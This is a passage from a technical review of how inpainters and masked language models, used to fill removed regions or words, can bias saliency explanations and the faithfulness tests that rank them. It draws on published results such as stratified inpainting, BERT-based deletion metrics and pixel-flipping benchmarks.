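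Fast diffusion models can leave such traces too. *ReState* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that produce an image in four steps instead of dozens. In its setup, generation starts from a noisy copy of the original image, including the object. The model forms a structured picture inside the mask at the first step and has few later steps to revise it, so the object's contours and textures often remain.

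They measured the result on 163 scenes that have an object-free version. With SDXL-Turbo, a four-step model, the filled regions had an average PSNR (a measure of pixel accuracy) of 9.86 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about a third of the brightness range. Their remedy finds similar background patches in the visible part of the image and pulls the early steps toward them. It raised the PSNR to 18.75 decibels, a typical error of about 12% of the range.

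Diffusion models are slow, so Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest using SDXL-Turbo to speed up their seal explanations. If the infill left traces of a seal in the ice, the detector might still report a seal, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the detector relies on the surroundings.

### Objects that were never there

A fill can also contain evidence for something new. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniPaint*, show holes in which an inpainting version of FLUX drew ships, human figures and floating canisters. They developed a score for such errors, called Context-Aware Feature Deviation (CFD). A segmentation model first divides the filled image into segments. A segment that lies entirely inside the filled region is suspicious, because background normally continues past the edge. The score has two parts:

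- how much each suspicious segment differs from its neighbors
- how much the filled region as a whole differs from its surroundings

A vision model measures both differences, and lower scores are better. Yu and colleagues computed the score for 300 of their own scenes and 1,000 from the public RORD collection.

| Inpainter | CFD, 300 scenes | CFD, RORD |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa | 0.353 | 0.466 |
| FLUX inpainting | 0.461 | 0.608 |
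| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 0.487 | 0.665 |
| OmniPaint (trained for removal) | 0.262 | 0.368 |

LaMa, the older model, scores better than both general-purpose diffusion models. It tends to extend the background texture and can leave ghostly traces, but it seems less able to invent a ship. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with other versions of the diffusion models. On RORD scenes, FLUX Fill scored 0.542 and SDXL inpainting 0.555, compared with 0.247 for their own FLUX-based removal model.

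These scores don't measure how often an unwanted object appears, because CFD also includes how well the infill fits its surroundings and penalizes real objects, such as a cup that stood behind the removed bottle. Mask size also affects the scores. When Zhou and colleagues extended the masks on one test set to cover shadows and reflections, FLUX Fill's score rose from 0.277 to 0.727. The other eight models' scores also rose, so part of the increase probably comes from the way CFD works, since larger masks have room for more segments.

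An object invented by the inpainter can raise or lower a region's apparent importance. If the inpainter fills a region next to a freight car with a ship, the ship can take probability away from "freight car", and the region will look more important than it was. If the inpainter adds a second freight car instead, the probability stays high and the region looks unimportant.

### Stable Diffusion's limits

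*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* tests how well Stable Diffusion draws the ImageNet classes. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers generated 20 images with the class name as the prompt, and kept the class if the classifier recognized at least half of them. Only 661 classes passed with ResNet and VGG, and 704 passed with a vision transformer.

Not all of the other classes are failures of the generator. ImageNet has one class for crane the bird and another for crane the machine, and a prompt with only the word "crane" can't distinguish them. The totals also differ between the two kinds of classifier, so some failures depend on the classifier. But the paper attributes the problem mainly to fine-grained classes, such as similar breeds of dog, which fits the common experience that image generators draw a generic dog more reliably than a specific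 breed.

Suppose a classifier recognizes that spaniel, and the mask covers its ear. Given the rest of the dog, a spaniel's ear is by far the most likely content. If the generator draws an average dog's ear instead, the predicted probability of the breed drops, and part of the importance assigned to the ear comes from the generator's inability to draw spaniels well. The researchers avoid this problem by leaving out images whose second most likely class the generator can't draw. They also suggest training the generator further on all the classifier's classes. Explaining arbitrary photographs would require this extra training, because the difficult classes couldn't be left out.

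When a mask covers more than half of the image, Stable Diffusion often adds a new object, partly because of the prompt. The researchers prompted it with the classifier's second-choice class, intending it to turn the existing object into that class, but it placed another object beside the first. A neutral prompt might produce fewer additions, but the generator's biases would still affect large holes more, because less of the image remains to constrain the infill.

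### Birds removed and birds kept

Agarwal and Nguyen directly tested whether a fill removes an object. They used a segmentation model to locate the bird in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced it in four ways, and ran the classifier Inception-v3 on the results. The last column shows MS-SSIM, a measure of visual similarity to the original photograph that equals 1 for identical images.

| What replaced the bird | Classifier accuracy | Similarity to the original |
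|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Gray | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| DeepFill-v1 | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Blur leaves much of the evidence in place. Blurred objects remain three times as recognizable as inpainted ones, and grayed-out objects 1.5 times, though Agarwal and Nguyen give the threefold figure for both. Objects replaced with noise are even less recognizable than inpainted ones, which points to a weakness of the test. Accuracy can fall because the evidence is gone or because the strange input confuses the classifier, and the second effect may explain the low score for noise. The test supports inpainting over blur, but it can't establish how inpainting compares with gray or noise.

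The 8.9% accuracy is also hard to interpret. It is far above chance, so something in the inpainted photographs still indicates the correct bird. This could be the habitat (which a conditional fill should leave unchanged), a tail that the segmentation model missed, or feathers that the inpainter drew. Only the inpainted feathers would be the generator's error, and accuracy can't distinguish among the three.

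In the reverse test, on 50 bird photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and had DeepFill-v1 replace everything else. DeepFill-v1 added feathers and beaks to backgrounds. It can copy texture from visible patches, and the only visible patches belonged to the bird. Agarwal and Nguyen judged the results by eye and report no count of the failures.

If the generator copies feathers into the masked region, the preservation map can be too small. The copied feathers help maintain the class score, so the search can mask more of the real bird without lowering the score.

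### Too little variety

A generator whose fills are all plausible can still cause a leak if it produces too few of the less common ones. In the film example, the second generator proposes only reasonable endings for the sentence, but it proposes criticism in 5% of cases instead of 20%. The extreme case is an inpainter that always returns the same completion, which is like always inserting "good" in the film example.

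Some settings of diffusion models reduce variety further. The *guidance scale* controls how strongly the prompt shapes the image, and high values tend to make the outputs more alike. For the seal edits, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used a guidance scale of 20, compared with 7.5 in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric*. They also fixed the random seed at 42 in all experiments, which lets other researchers reproduce the edits but hides how much the detector's output would vary with other fills. The team chose these settings because the images looked reliable, but that doesn't ensure that the fills occur in the right proportions.

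### Associations from the generator's training data

A generator learns which things occur together in its training data. If those data differ from the classifier's inputs, the generator introduces outside associations into the explanation. Agarwal and Nguyen limited this risk by using inpainters trained on the same photograph collections as their classifiers. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned web images, which probably include few drone photographs of seals on ice. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models carry such implicit assumptions.

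These assumptions can be hard to detect. The researchers observed that removing one seal sometimes made the detector more confident about another seal in the same image. They call this a context effect, and it may well be one, but the generated ice could also have been a more typical background than the real ice. The edit alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

In text, the associations include social stereotypes, because masked language models learn from what people write. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier scores short profiles of job applicants. It gives 0.80 to a profile that begins "She works as a nurse" and 0.60 to the same profile with "He". Suppose both pronouns are equally common in such profiles, but the language model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 before "works as a nurse".

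| | Equal probabilities | Stereotyped generator |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Attribution of "she" | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Attribution of "he" | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The generator's stereotype nearly hides the classifier's bias in the woman's profile and exaggerates it in the man's. Someone who checked only profiles of female nurses might conclude that the pronoun hardly matters.

If nine out of ten nurses in the profiles were women, 0.9 would be the correct probability for "she". The word's attribution would then be small because the word is predictable, as it would be for any predictable word, and not because the generator made an error. An auditor who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the generator relied on a stereotype or an accurate statistic.

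The difference between the two attributions is 0.20 in both columns because the method subtracts the same average from both outputs. Swapping the words and comparing the outputs directly is therefore a better way to find out whether a classifier treats "he" and "she" differently. This comparison doesn't need a generator, but the researcher must already know which alternative to test.

### Changing the generator and repeating the fill

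One way to check for the leak is to repeat the explanation with a different generator, which is the counterpart of randomizing the classifier. If two generators give average outputs of 0.765 and 0.894, at least one of them must be wrong by at least 0.0645, half the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two generators trained on the same pictures can make the same mistakes.

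Agarwal and Nguyen replaced DeepFill-v1 with DeepFill-v2 and report that their overall results did not change significantly. This is only somewhat reassuring, because DeepFill-v2 is the successor to DeepFill-v1 and shares some of its developers, and because overall scores can stay the same while the maps of individual photographs change.

Chang and colleagues' experiments with FIDO show a much larger effect. Replacing the variational autoencoder with the GAN greatly improved the saliency metric but worsened the localization error. The classifier and the search stayed the same, so the choice between these two generators clearly affects what the map highlights.

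Direct comparisons of this kind are rare for newer generators. Lindl and colleagues compared the stability of explanations made with LaMa and DeepFill, but stability doesn't measure how much the two sets of maps differ. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues chose among four inpainters by eye. They could have run the seal detector on the output of all four to see whether the choice affected their conclusions.

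Drawing several fills from one generator shows random variation but not the generator's bias. In the film example, more samples from the second generator bring the estimate closer to the wrong value, 0.894. Small samples can also look misleadingly consistent. Ten draws from this generator have a 60% chance of including neither "bad" nor "dull", in which case the classifier's output would be at least 0.93 for every draw.

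### Looking at the fills

Publishing the fills next to the saliency map takes almost no effort and lets anyone spot the worst errors, such as a ship in a hole that should contain only water. The seal researchers discovered the missing boats by inspection and could not have found them from the detector's scores alone. For text, the equivalent is a list of the most frequent replacements with the classifier's output for each, as in Harbecke's thesis.

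People can inspect only a sample of thousands of fills, so an automatic filter would help. CFD could flag suspicious fills. *PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for removing objects from images and videos, uses a GPT model to compare the picture before and after the edit and name any unintended new object, such as a "ghost figure" or "floating object". An explanation method could discard or regenerate fills that fail such a check. But discarding every fill that contains an object would create its own bias, because real photographs often have objects behind other objects.

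People inspecting the infill also miss some errors, as with the two seal edits that looked similar but gave opposite results. A classifier can respond to texture that people overlook, and a more realistic generator makes such errors harder to notice.

### Comparing fills with a known answer

The strongest checks rely on cases where the right answer is known. In a simple check of this kind, Major and colleagues filled random holes in healthy tissue in their mammogram study and found that the classifier performed almost as well as before. The same check could use empty ice for the seal detector or a patch of sky for a freight car classifier.

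Other checks use photographs of the same scene with and without the object. RORD contains about 3,000 short fixed-camera clips of something moving through a scene, each with a photograph of the empty scene. Yu and colleagues took 3,300 pairs of photographs. Developers use such pairs to score inpainters, but researchers could also use them to measure the leak by running the classifier on the filled image and on the photograph of the empty scene, then comparing the outputs. A consistent difference over many scenes would mean that the fill misrepresents how the classifier responds when the object is absent.

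The existing pairs cover a narrow range. According to Li and colleagues, more than 2,500 of the RORD clips show people. Physically removing a person also removes the shadow and any reflections, while an inpainter that changes only the masked pixels leaves them in the image. Part of the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two images would then come from the shadow.

*ClickRemoval* (2026), which presents a tool for removing objects with a click, criticizes tests that use the original image as the reference, because the object is still in it. Its own test set uses edited images without the object as references. These can contain editing errors, so a fill that matches them isn't necessarily correct.

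Comparing the classifier's outputs is better than comparing pixels. *PROVE* reports that two common measures of pixel accuracy rose when a video model used fewer generation steps, although its output looked clearly worse. Visual realism isn't sufficient either. *Recoverability-Aware Evaluation of Diffusion Video Inpainting and Object Removal* (2026) separates hidden pixels that other frames of a video reveal from those that no frame reveals. The table compares a model that reuses content from other frames with one that generates it by diffusion, using perceptual distance from the correct content (lower is better).

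| Hidden pixels | E2FGVI-HQ (reuses content) | DiffuEraser (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible within five frames | 0.169 | 0.196 |
| Not visible in other frames | 0.360 | 0.325 |

The diffusion model is better at filling in content that no frame shows, but worse when nearby frames show it. A single photograph has no other frames, so every fill is a guess at unseen content.

The empty photograph is the right reference for real absence, but not for the conditional average, which should sometimes include an object. The definition of that average suggests a different check, which uses a large, unselected set of photographs with randomly placed masks. If the generator's distribution is correct, the classifier's average output for any chosen class should be the same before and after infilling. Some fills will add the class and raise the output, while others will remove it and lower the output,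 but these changes should cancel out. If the average for "freight car" falls from 0.0010 to 0.0007, the generator produces too little evidence for freight cars. The set must include photographs without freight cars, since otherwise some fall is expected. Passing this check doesn't prove that the generator is right, because errors in different scenes can also cancel out.

Researchers can measure a generator's error exactly on synthetic data. They choose the conditional distribution themselves, so they can calculate the correct average and subtract it from the generator's. Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment already has suitable data, although it used the exact correlations instead of a learned generator. Repeating the explanations with a learned generator would isolate the generator's effect on them. Synthetic data are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, because a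 generator that succeeds on 20 simple features may still fail on photographs.

### Constant fills and better generators

Supporters of infilling can reply that constant fills are biased too. A gray square is in effect a generator that puts all its probability on gray, and choosing gray is as arbitrary as choosing an inpainter. Jain and colleagues found that LIME's explanations of a ResNet changed almost completely with the fill color. Blur removes too little. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32.

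This reply is right that no fill is neutral, and in many cases the inpainter's bias will be smaller than a gray square's. But the inpainter's bias is harder to detect. A gray square is obvious, and its effects, such as a tendency to predict "jigsaw puzzle", are similar from one photograph to the next. An inpainter's errors vary with the scene and look like part of it, so a reader of the saliency map has no reason to suspect them unless the researchers publish the fills.

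The second reply is that generators improve. In their slides on FIDO, Chang and colleagues named the quality of conditional generators as a technical limitation and called for progress. Generators have improved a great deal since then, which also makes the checks faster. Zhou and colleagues report 0.42 seconds per image for a one-step version of SDXL, compared with 6.01 seconds for the ordinary inpainting version. At those speeds, generating LIME's 1,000 copies would take 7 minutes instead of 100, so repeating an explanation with a second generator becomes practical.

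Much of this progress, however, is in removing objects. A generator that removes objects perfectly never restores them, even when the surroundings make them likely, so it can move an explanation further from the conditional average. The usual scores also measure the quality of only one fill per image. A generator that always produces the same excellent fill can therefore rank above one that produces different fills in the right proportions, although the second would give the more accurate attribution.

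## Testing faithfulness with infilled inputs

Most tests of faithfulness also remove parts of the input, so researchers have to choose a fill for the test as well as for the explanation. A test that uses the same fill as one of the explanation methods gives that method an advantage.

In Harbecke's fragment "good film, but very glum", for example, deletion ranks "good" first and infilling ranks "film" first. Suppose a test removes each method's top-ranked word and records the drop in the model's score. Deletion wins if the test deletes the word, and infilling wins if the test inserts BERT's replacements, because each method ranks words by the drop that its own kind of removal causes.

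Leave-one-out ranks image regions or tokens by how much the model's score drops when each is replaced with a given fill. The first step of a deletion test with the same fill measures that drop again, so no other ranking can do better at this step. Other rankings may do better at later steps, because the test removes several parts together, while leave-one-out removes them one at a time. A method can therefore score worse than others on a test that uses its own fill, but getting the best score on such a test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

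### The reversal on SST-2

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization with AUC_rep, a version of the deletion metric that they designed to avoid damaged text. They replaced each token with one sampled from BERT's predictions instead of deleting it, and stopped at 20% of the tokens because BERT was trained to fill in only a small part of a text at a time. Lower scores are still better. On 700 SST-2 sentences, input marginalization scored 0.4972, compared with 0.5170 for the unknown token and 0.5284 for zero erasure (the padding token).

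BERT supplied the replacements for both the winning method and the test, so Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison, adding plain deletion as both an explanation method and a test.

| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
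| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |

On both datasets, input marginalization ranks best of the four methods when the test uses BERT and worst when the test deletes words. Plain deletion ranks best when the test deletes words and, on SST-2, worst when the test uses BERT.

Input marginalization's lead over the padding token was also much smaller in the repeat, at 0.0048 compared with 0.0312 in the original study, and the padding and unknown tokens swapped ranks. The procedures differed slightly. Pham and colleagues say their test inserted BERT's top suggestion instead of a sampled token, and they averaged over only ten candidates when computing the attributions.

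The reversal also appeared on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the words. Input marginalization scored 0.4798 against 0.4998 for deletion in the replacement test, and 0.4981 against 0.4416 in the deletion test. But something besides the generator must have changed too, perhaps the classifier or the tokenization, because deletion's score in the deletion test rose from 0.4241 to 0.4416 even though that test uses no language model to fill gaps. Explaining with BERT and testing with RoBERTa would show how much of the advantage depends on using the same generator for both.

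Pham and colleagues point out that insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias in principle, since they also remove words, so they turned to ROAR and human annotations. Input marginalization showed no clear advantage over deletion on either. The reversal is not evidence for either method, because deleting a word and replacing it affect a classifier differently, and each test measures only one of these effects.

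### Inpainters and gray fills in image tests

Chang and colleagues tested FIDO on 1,533 photographs that ResNet classified correctly. They removed pixels in order of saliency and filled the holes with FIDO's own GAN. They then counted how many pixels they had to replace to lower the log-odds by a given share of the drop caused by replacing every pixel. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest pixels.

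They acknowledge that this version of FIDO may be better suited to a test that uses the GAN. But they reply that two other versions, which fill with a variational autoencoder or an average of nearby pixels, also beat the versions with constant fills.

This makes it unlikely that the result comes only from quirks of one GAN. But all three winning fills extend the surroundings into the hole, so explanations made with them assign little importance to content that the surroundings predict. A test with the GAN has the same tendency, so it could favor all fills of this kind. However, FIDO's maps came from the preservation objective while the test removes pixels, so the explanation and the test match less closely here than they do for leave-one-out.

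The comparison with meaningful perturbation is less fair. Chang and colleagues gave both methods the same penalty on mask size to put them "on equal footing", but they report in their appendix that meaningful perturbation needs roughly five times the penalty to produce similar-looking maps.

Agarwal and Nguyen's result is stronger evidence for infilling because their infilled maps scored better even in a test that used gray, which circularity can't explain.

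When tested with a different fill, infilling therefore did better than the alternative on images but worse on text. This is possibly because a gray patch disturbs an image classifier far more than a single missing word disturbs a text classifier, so gray fills cause more errors that an inpainter can correct.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports gains on two tests for RISE+, a modified version of RISE, which explains a prediction by averaging over many random masks. On ResNet-50, RISE+ improved the ordinary deletion score by 14% and the score on a variant called Deletion+ by 25%. On VGG16, the gains were 7% and 16%. If Deletion+ and RISE+ handle out-of-distribution inputs in the same way, that similarity could explain part of the larger gain on Deletion+, but not the gain on the ordinary deletion test.

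Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, deliberately match the explanation to the test by training a network to produce the saliency map with the best insertion and deletion scores. During training, they replace the removed pixels with zeros, blur or random noise, chosen at random each time. The table shows their results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, as the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

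| Method | Tested with noise | Tested with zeros | Tested with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order with all three fills, which the researchers take as a sign of stability. But the network was trained with all three, and its lead over RISE ranges from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. A test with an inpainter would show whether the network keeps its lead with a fill it was not trained on.

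Optimizing for these scores has another risk. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a high insertion score shows only that the kept pixels are enough to produce the output on the altered image. The classifier may reach that output through a different internal computation than it used on the original, even if the rest of the image is infilled.

### Stratified inpainting

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf developed a test that uses Stable Diffusion to judge existing explanation methods. They call it *stratified inpainting* and describe it in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. For each photograph, the test works as follows:

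1. Compute the method's saliency map for the predicted class and reduce it to one value for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Mask the top 10% of the patches.
3. Have Stable Diffusion fill the masked patches, with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class as the prompt.
4. Run the classifier on the result. If its top prediction is not the class named in the prompt, the score is 0.
5. If the prediction did switch to that class, compute the method's map for the new class on the filled image, and find its most important patches. The score is the share of them that lie in the filled area or were already important for that class in the original image.
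6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with larger masks, up to 50% of the patches.

The researchers average the scores over all photographs for each mask size, then use the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Suppose a 10% mask covers 20 patches and the prediction switches to the second-ranked class. If 15 of the 20 most important patches for the new class lie in the permitted areas, the score is 0.75.

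Gray fills often push classifiers toward "jigsaw puzzle", and the usual tests count this as a successful removal. Requiring a particular new class avoids this, because a change to "jigsaw puzzle" scores 0. The drawback is that a removal also scores 0 if it destroys the evidence for the original class and the classifier then chooses its third-ranked class.

The test also changes which methods rank highest. For the three convolutional classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG and AlexNet), SmoothGrad ranks first in tests that delete pixels, blur them or replace them with the mean color. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image. With stratified inpainting, the top method is instead Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer of the network, or FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers.

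Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad does well in the usual tests because its maps scatter importance across the image. Removing scattered pixels leaves a speckled picture that causes the classifier to make errors. This is plausible, but the new test may favor compact maps regardless of their faithfulness. Stable Diffusion fills isolated pixels badly, and it can paint a recognizable object more easily into one large hole than into many small ones. SmoothGrad's low rank in the new test could thus reflect the inpainter's limitations as well as how faithful the maps are.

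### Separation from random maps

Cohen and colleagues judged the test by how well it distinguishes real saliency maps from random ones. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average score and the score of random maps.

| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mean color | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
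| Stratified inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Stratified inpainting separates them best for all three classifiers. For a vision transformer, it scores 0.57, but blur and the mean color score about the same. This suggests that constant fills disturb this classifier less.

Part of the separation probably comes from step 5 rather than the inpainting. If a random map is redrawn each time, its most important patches for the new class are unrelated to the filled area. With 10% masks, two unrelated sets of patches together cover 19% of the image on average, so a random map that switches the prediction gets an average score of 0.19. With 50% masks, it gets 0.75. A method that returned the same map for every image and class would get 1 whenever the prediction switched, because its important patches would always lie in the filled area. Consistent maps therefore score higher in this step, even if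 they are consistent because the method ignores the classifier. When the researchers left out this step, the methods' scores moved closer together.

Good separation from random maps is also weak evidence that a test measures faithfulness. A test that rewarded any map centered on the main object would achieve it, whether or not the classifier relied on that object.

### Does a prompted fill still test removal?

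When the prompt names a different class, the inpainter removes evidence for the original class and adds evidence for the named one. If the model's prediction switches to the named class, this shows that new content in the region can outweigh what remains visible. Jojic and colleagues similarly use steered edits to search for content that overturns an answer.

Suppose a classifier recognizes a freight car by the rails, and its second-ranked class is "passenger car". A faithful map would highlight the rails, but Stable Diffusion would have little room there to draw a passenger car, so the prediction might not switch. A map that highlighted the body of the car would leave room for windows and doors, so the prediction probably would switch, and the less faithful map would score better.

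Cohen and colleagues chose the 50% limit to keep Stable Diffusion from adding another object. It could still do so with smaller masks, though probably less often. They also tried prompting with the tenth-ranked class. The results were slightly less stable, but the best methods stayed the same and random maps were still clearly distinguishable from them. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which class the prompt names. Their other two variations left out step 5 or filled individual pixels instead of patches. None of the three used a prompt without a class. An unprompted fill would have shown how much of the ranking depends on adding evidence.

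The user study has a different limitation. Twenty-two people gave 656 responses about photographs for which stratified inpainting and one of the usual tests favored different methods. They saw both saliency maps and chose the one that better fit the image and the predicted class. They overwhelmingly preferred the map from the method that stratified inpainting favored, and mostly agreed with each other.

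This agreement between people and the test supports plausibility but not faithfulness, although Cohen and colleagues take it as evidence of both. The participants could see the photograph and the class but not how the classifier worked. In the freight car example, most people would choose the map that highlights the car. People and the test could agree because both favor compact maps on the main object, even if neither tracks what the classifier used. To test faithfulness, the researchers could have used a classifier with a known shortcut and checked whether the test favored the map that revealed it.

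### Counterfactual editors for language models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, apply a similar idea to explanations of *autoregressive* language models, which predict each token from the text before it. Unlike BERT, these models have not learned to handle mask tokens, so masking words could disrupt them more.

The test needs a second language model as an editor. To train it, the researchers hide a random 5% to 50% of the tokens in each text, add the text's label, and have the editor reproduce the full text. For example, they might hide "clear" and "purpose" in "a clear sense of purpose" and add the label "positive". This teaches the editor to fill gaps so that the text fits the label. The researchers train three editors, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6 billion parameters.

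The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions, then gives the editor the masked text and the label that the explained model ranked second. If the edited text doesn't change the model's prediction, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The attribution method's score is the average percentage of tokens masked, with failures counted as 50%, and a lower score is better.

They ran the test on two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained to follow general instructions. To check whether altered texts were in-distribution, they used the explained model's probabilities to score how unlikely each text was. They set a threshold that 99% of 200 original texts fell below, then counted how many altered texts exceeded it. The table gives the range over three attribution methods on SST-2.

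| How the test replaces tokens | Above the threshold, fine-tuned | Above the threshold, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Erasing | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocking attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the editors clearly produce more normal text than any other replacement. The fine-tuned column is harder to interpret. Texts full of mask tokens exceeded the threshold less often than the original texts did, which suggests that the check had stopped working. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead read the column as a sign that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged input, though they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that such a check depends on.

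They then tested whether the choice of replacement changes the ranking of attribution methods. For each of 200 texts, they ranked the methods by how many tokens each needed, and correlated the rankings across all seven replacements. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacements gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors gave rankings similar to one another, and the other replacements gave very different rankings.

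This shows that the fill can determine which explanation ranks highest, at least for a model without task-specific training. The editors' agreement is weaker evidence that their ranking is right, because all three learned the same task from similar examples and could share the same faults.

Erasure, which sets a token's numerical representation to zero, did well on SST-2. With the smallest editor, it needed 35.5% of the tokens on the fine-tuned model and 40.8% on the instruction-tuned one, compared with 44.6% and 44.8% for random attributions. A matching fill can't explain this success, because erasure uses a constant fill and the test uses generated text. The study included no explanation method based on infilling, so it can't show whether the editors would give one an advantage. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, no method consistently beat random attributions for the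 instruction-tuned model.

The editor is given a target label, so the test has the same problem as prompting for a class. In a short review, the editor can fill almost any gap with "not" or "boring", which may reveal little about the word that was replaced. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention the related risk that the editor may exploit the explained model's shortcuts to change the label.

### Forty tests of the same explanations

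*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured how much the results of image tests differ. *Pixel flipping* is a general name for tests like the deletion metric. The paper combined five fills, four superpixel sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 tests, and ran each on the same 100 ImageNet photographs. The fills were the mean color, patches from random training images, a single color drawn from the photograph, a classical inpainting algorithm that extends nearby pixels without a learned model, and a diffusion model.

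Removing the most important superpixels first produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, when the test removed the most important parts first, integrated gradients ranked first if training patches filled the gaps but last if a diffusion model did. When the test removed the least important parts first, integrated gradients ranked last with training patches and first with the diffusion model. Someone promoting a new method could therefore choose a test that ranks it first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also reports that different tests produce conflicting rankings.

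To compare fills, Blücher and colleagues removed superpixels in random order and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability for the original class. They call this the R-OMS score and treat a high value as a sign that the classifier still responds reliably. The diffusion model scored highest. Although training patches come from real photographs, they scored low because they don't match the rest of the image.

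In a vision transformer, the diffusion fills also had nearly the same effect as dropping the patches' tokens, including on the network's internal activity. Dropping tokens requires no invented content, so this similarity is one of the better arguments for infilling. But an important weakness of the R-OMS score is that it measures how much evidence for the original class remains, so a high score can mean that the fill is natural, that the generator put the removed object back, or both.

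The R-OMS score also helps explain the conflicting rankings. If the probability collapses whichever parts the test removes, even a perfect map can hardly make it fall faster. Let R be the area for random removal, M the area when the most important parts go first, and L the area when the least important parts go first. A good map makes M small and L large, so its gains over random removal are

gain from most important first = R − M

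gain from least important first = L − R

The first gain can't exceed R, and the second can't exceed 1 − R. A fill with a low R thus leaves little room to distinguish methods in one direction, and a fill with a high R leaves little room in the other. Blücher and colleagues add the two gains, which cancels R:

symmetric relevance gain = L − M

This measure produced only seven different rankings in the 40 tests, and the remaining disagreements involved methods that were ranked next to each other or near the bottom. The measure makes results easier to compare, but the agreement doesn't prove that the shared ranking is correct.

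It also doesn't remove the advantage of a matching fill. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values for superpixels with four of the fills and tested each version with all four. The table shows how much symmetric relevance gain each version loses compared with the version whose fill matches the test.

| Fill used to explain | Tested with mean color | Tested with training patches | Tested with one image color | Tested with classical inpainting |
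|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean color | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training patches | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| One image color | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Classical inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

Shapley values computed with the same fill as the test came first in three of the four tests and a close second in the other. When the test used classical inpainting, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and those computed with the mean color scored 0.40. The best method other than Shapley values was *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the output score backward through the network. It scored 0.35. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values came out ahead. But the mismatch lowered their score by 0.07, more than their remaining lead of 0.05, so if the methods had been closer, the choice of fill could have changed which one ranked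 first.

This comparison excludes the diffusion model because computing Shapley values with it would have taken too long. The closest substitute in the table is classical inpainting, which can't generate missing object parts such as an eye or a wheel.

### A crossed design

A *crossed design* explains with several fills and tests every explanation with every fill, as Blücher and colleagues did. Pham and colleagues' SST-2 results contain a small version of it, with two fills in both roles. For fills A and B, let a be A's lead over B when the test uses A, and b be B's lead over A when the test uses B. Then

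advantage of a matching fill = (a + b) / 2

overall lead of A = (a − b) / 2

The next table applies these formulas to three published comparisons. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Fill A and fill B | a | b | Advantage of matching | Overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and deletion, SST-2 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.032 | Deletion, 0.017 |
| BERT and deletion, e-SNLI | 0.051 | 0.141 | 0.096 | Deletion, 0.045 |
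| Classical inpainting and mean color, ImageNet | 0.070 | 0.044 | 0.057 | Inpainting, 0.013 |

The overall leads warrant caution because the two tests may not use comparable scales. BERT often restores the word that the test removes, so scores may differ less in the BERT test than in the deletion test, which would exaggerate deletion's lead. Including random rankings in every test and dividing each method's gain by the spread of scores in that test would make the results easier to compare.

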